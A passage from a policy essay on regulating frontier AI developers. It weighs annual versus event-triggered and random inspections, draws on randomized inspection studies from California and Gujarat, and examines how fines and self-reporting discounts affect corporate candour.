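If an auditor comes once a year on a random date, the chance of arriving during a problem depends on how long the problem lasts. The gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months, so the chance would have been about 92 per cent, though the auditor would still have had to notice the gap. For a problem that lasts two weeks, the chance is about 4 per cent.

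Models change faster than annual audits can follow. If a developer releases a new model every three months, an auditor who comes each January will examine four releases, three of which the company has probably already replaced. In-house models can change even faster. An annual audit is better suited to things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, whether managers follow the framework and whether the logs are complete.

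A regulator can cover some of the rest by visiting in response to events such as an incident report, a tip from an employee, the start of an unusually large training run, or a change that weakens the safety framework. Speed matters after an incident because memories fade and the company may stop running the model involved. California took eleven weeks to subpoena OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, the Attorney General announced a formal investigation in August, and he served the subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

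If inspectors visit only when a company reports a problem, the company can avoid visits by staying silent. Some triggers should therefore be outside its control, such as complaints from other companies, and some visits should still be random. The monitoring duty that OpenAI wants California to adopt, described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would produce more warnings between visits. But the company would see those warnings first, so inspectors would need to check that it passed them on.

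### Random safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms, each matched by industry, region and, as closely as possible, size. The study counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspections often lead firms to keep fuller logs, which could make a useful inspection seem to increase injuries.

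After an inspection, firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than expected from the comparison, and injury costs were 26 per cent lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Inspected firms had no detectable loss of jobs or sales and were about as likely as the others to stay in business.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) compared the analysis to a clinical trial. The U.S. Department of Labor was more cautious and rated the causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't know which firms had entered the draw but not been selected, so they had to construct a comparison group, and inspectors had some freedom to skip selected firms. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) makes the finding more credible. It examined randomly assigned federal inspections and also found about 9 per cent fewer serious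 injuries over five years.

Levine suggests that firms may have fixed a violation, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety. None of these necessarily requires a large fine. The effect on an AI developer could be weaker, because its engineers often know more about the hazards than an inspector does. The study also leaves out firms that behaved better because they feared a visit, so the threat of inspection may achieve more than the study measured.

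### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The second experiment took place in Gujarat, the Indian state where random assignment had made pollution auditors more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the rate of inspections at 480 factories and left inspections at another 480 unchanged. The regulator normally chose which factories to visit, but a lottery assigned the extra visits.

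In one estimate in the supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, factories with extra inspections met pollution limits about 2.5 percentage points more often than those without, which met them about 60 per cent of the time. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Letters reminding factories of the limits had no significant effect either.

The researchers attribute this result to the random visits going to the wrong factories. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters, the plants the regulator was most willing to punish. In terms of the formula, the experiment raised v for many factories where F was close to zero.

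The supplement's figures imply that at any given stage of a case, officials left a factory alone about 70 per cent of the time, even when its last reading was more than five times the limit. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which inspections were part of the experiment, so they can't have been deliberately lenient towards the factories with extra visits.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the direct comparison. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Johnson and colleagues similarly found that better targeting of inspections at American workplaces could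 have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

The Californian inspections were random too, but only within industries the agency already knew to be dangerous, so inspectors were likely to find something worth fixing. Safety hazards may also be cheaper to fix than factory emissions.

A regulator overseeing five frontier developers can visit them all, but it still has to choose which models, teams and records to examine at each one. The Gujarat result suggests that inspectors should spend most of their time on whatever looks most suspicious and keep the random sample small. They also need penalties for ordinary violations, or most visits will have no consequences.

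### Would heavy penalties discourage candour?

A developer that could lose $1.5 billion over an incident has a strong reason not to report it. Its staff may stop writing down their doubts, and its lawyers may advise against inviting outside investigators. OpenAI's recent experience could strengthen that reluctance. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the company said it had notified affected organisations, published its findings and strengthened its safeguards. California still sued it over how it tested its models. The suit is not about OpenAI's disclosures, but another developer might conclude that openness had done little to help OpenAI.

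A penalty's effect depends on what it punishes. Levine writes that in the late 1980s the federal workplace safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, presumably because the plants recorded more of their injuries once concealment had become expensive, not because they had become twice as dangerous.

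Regulators can also reduce the fine for a company that reports itself. Suppose Larkspur faces a $1.5 billion fine and a 30 per cent chance that an auditor will find the re-marking. Staying silent would cost it $450 million on average, so it will confess only if the reduced fine is lower than that. The reduced fine must also exceed the $50 million that Larkspur gained, or it could break the rules, confess and keep a profit. Any amount between $50 million and $450 million would meet both conditions.

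In general, the reduced fine must lie between G and v × d × F. Such a fine exists only if v × d × F exceeds G, which is the original condition for deterrence, so a discount can't make up for a full fine that is too small. The discount also has to be very large when detection is unlikely. If the auditor had a 5 per cent chance of finding the re-marking, Larkspur would save money by confessing only if the discount exceeded 95 per cent.

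Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered reduced fines to companies that report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. The agency may still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations caused serious harm don't qualify. An AI law could copy most of this, though it would need a way to estimate what a developer gained from an early release or a skipped test.

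The Illinois Act ties its fines to the severity of the violation and contains no reduction for self-reporting, although the Attorney General could agree to a lower sum in a settlement. It instead encourages candour by exempting incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's own annual report, due from 2029, will contain only anonymised totals. However, this confidentiality also spares companies some of the bad publicity that would otherwise make up for a small fine. A legislature that wanted to add a discount for self-reporting would have to raise the fines first, because even a 75 per cent reduction on $1 million would save a developer only $750,000, and the reported incident could cost it far more in lost customers.
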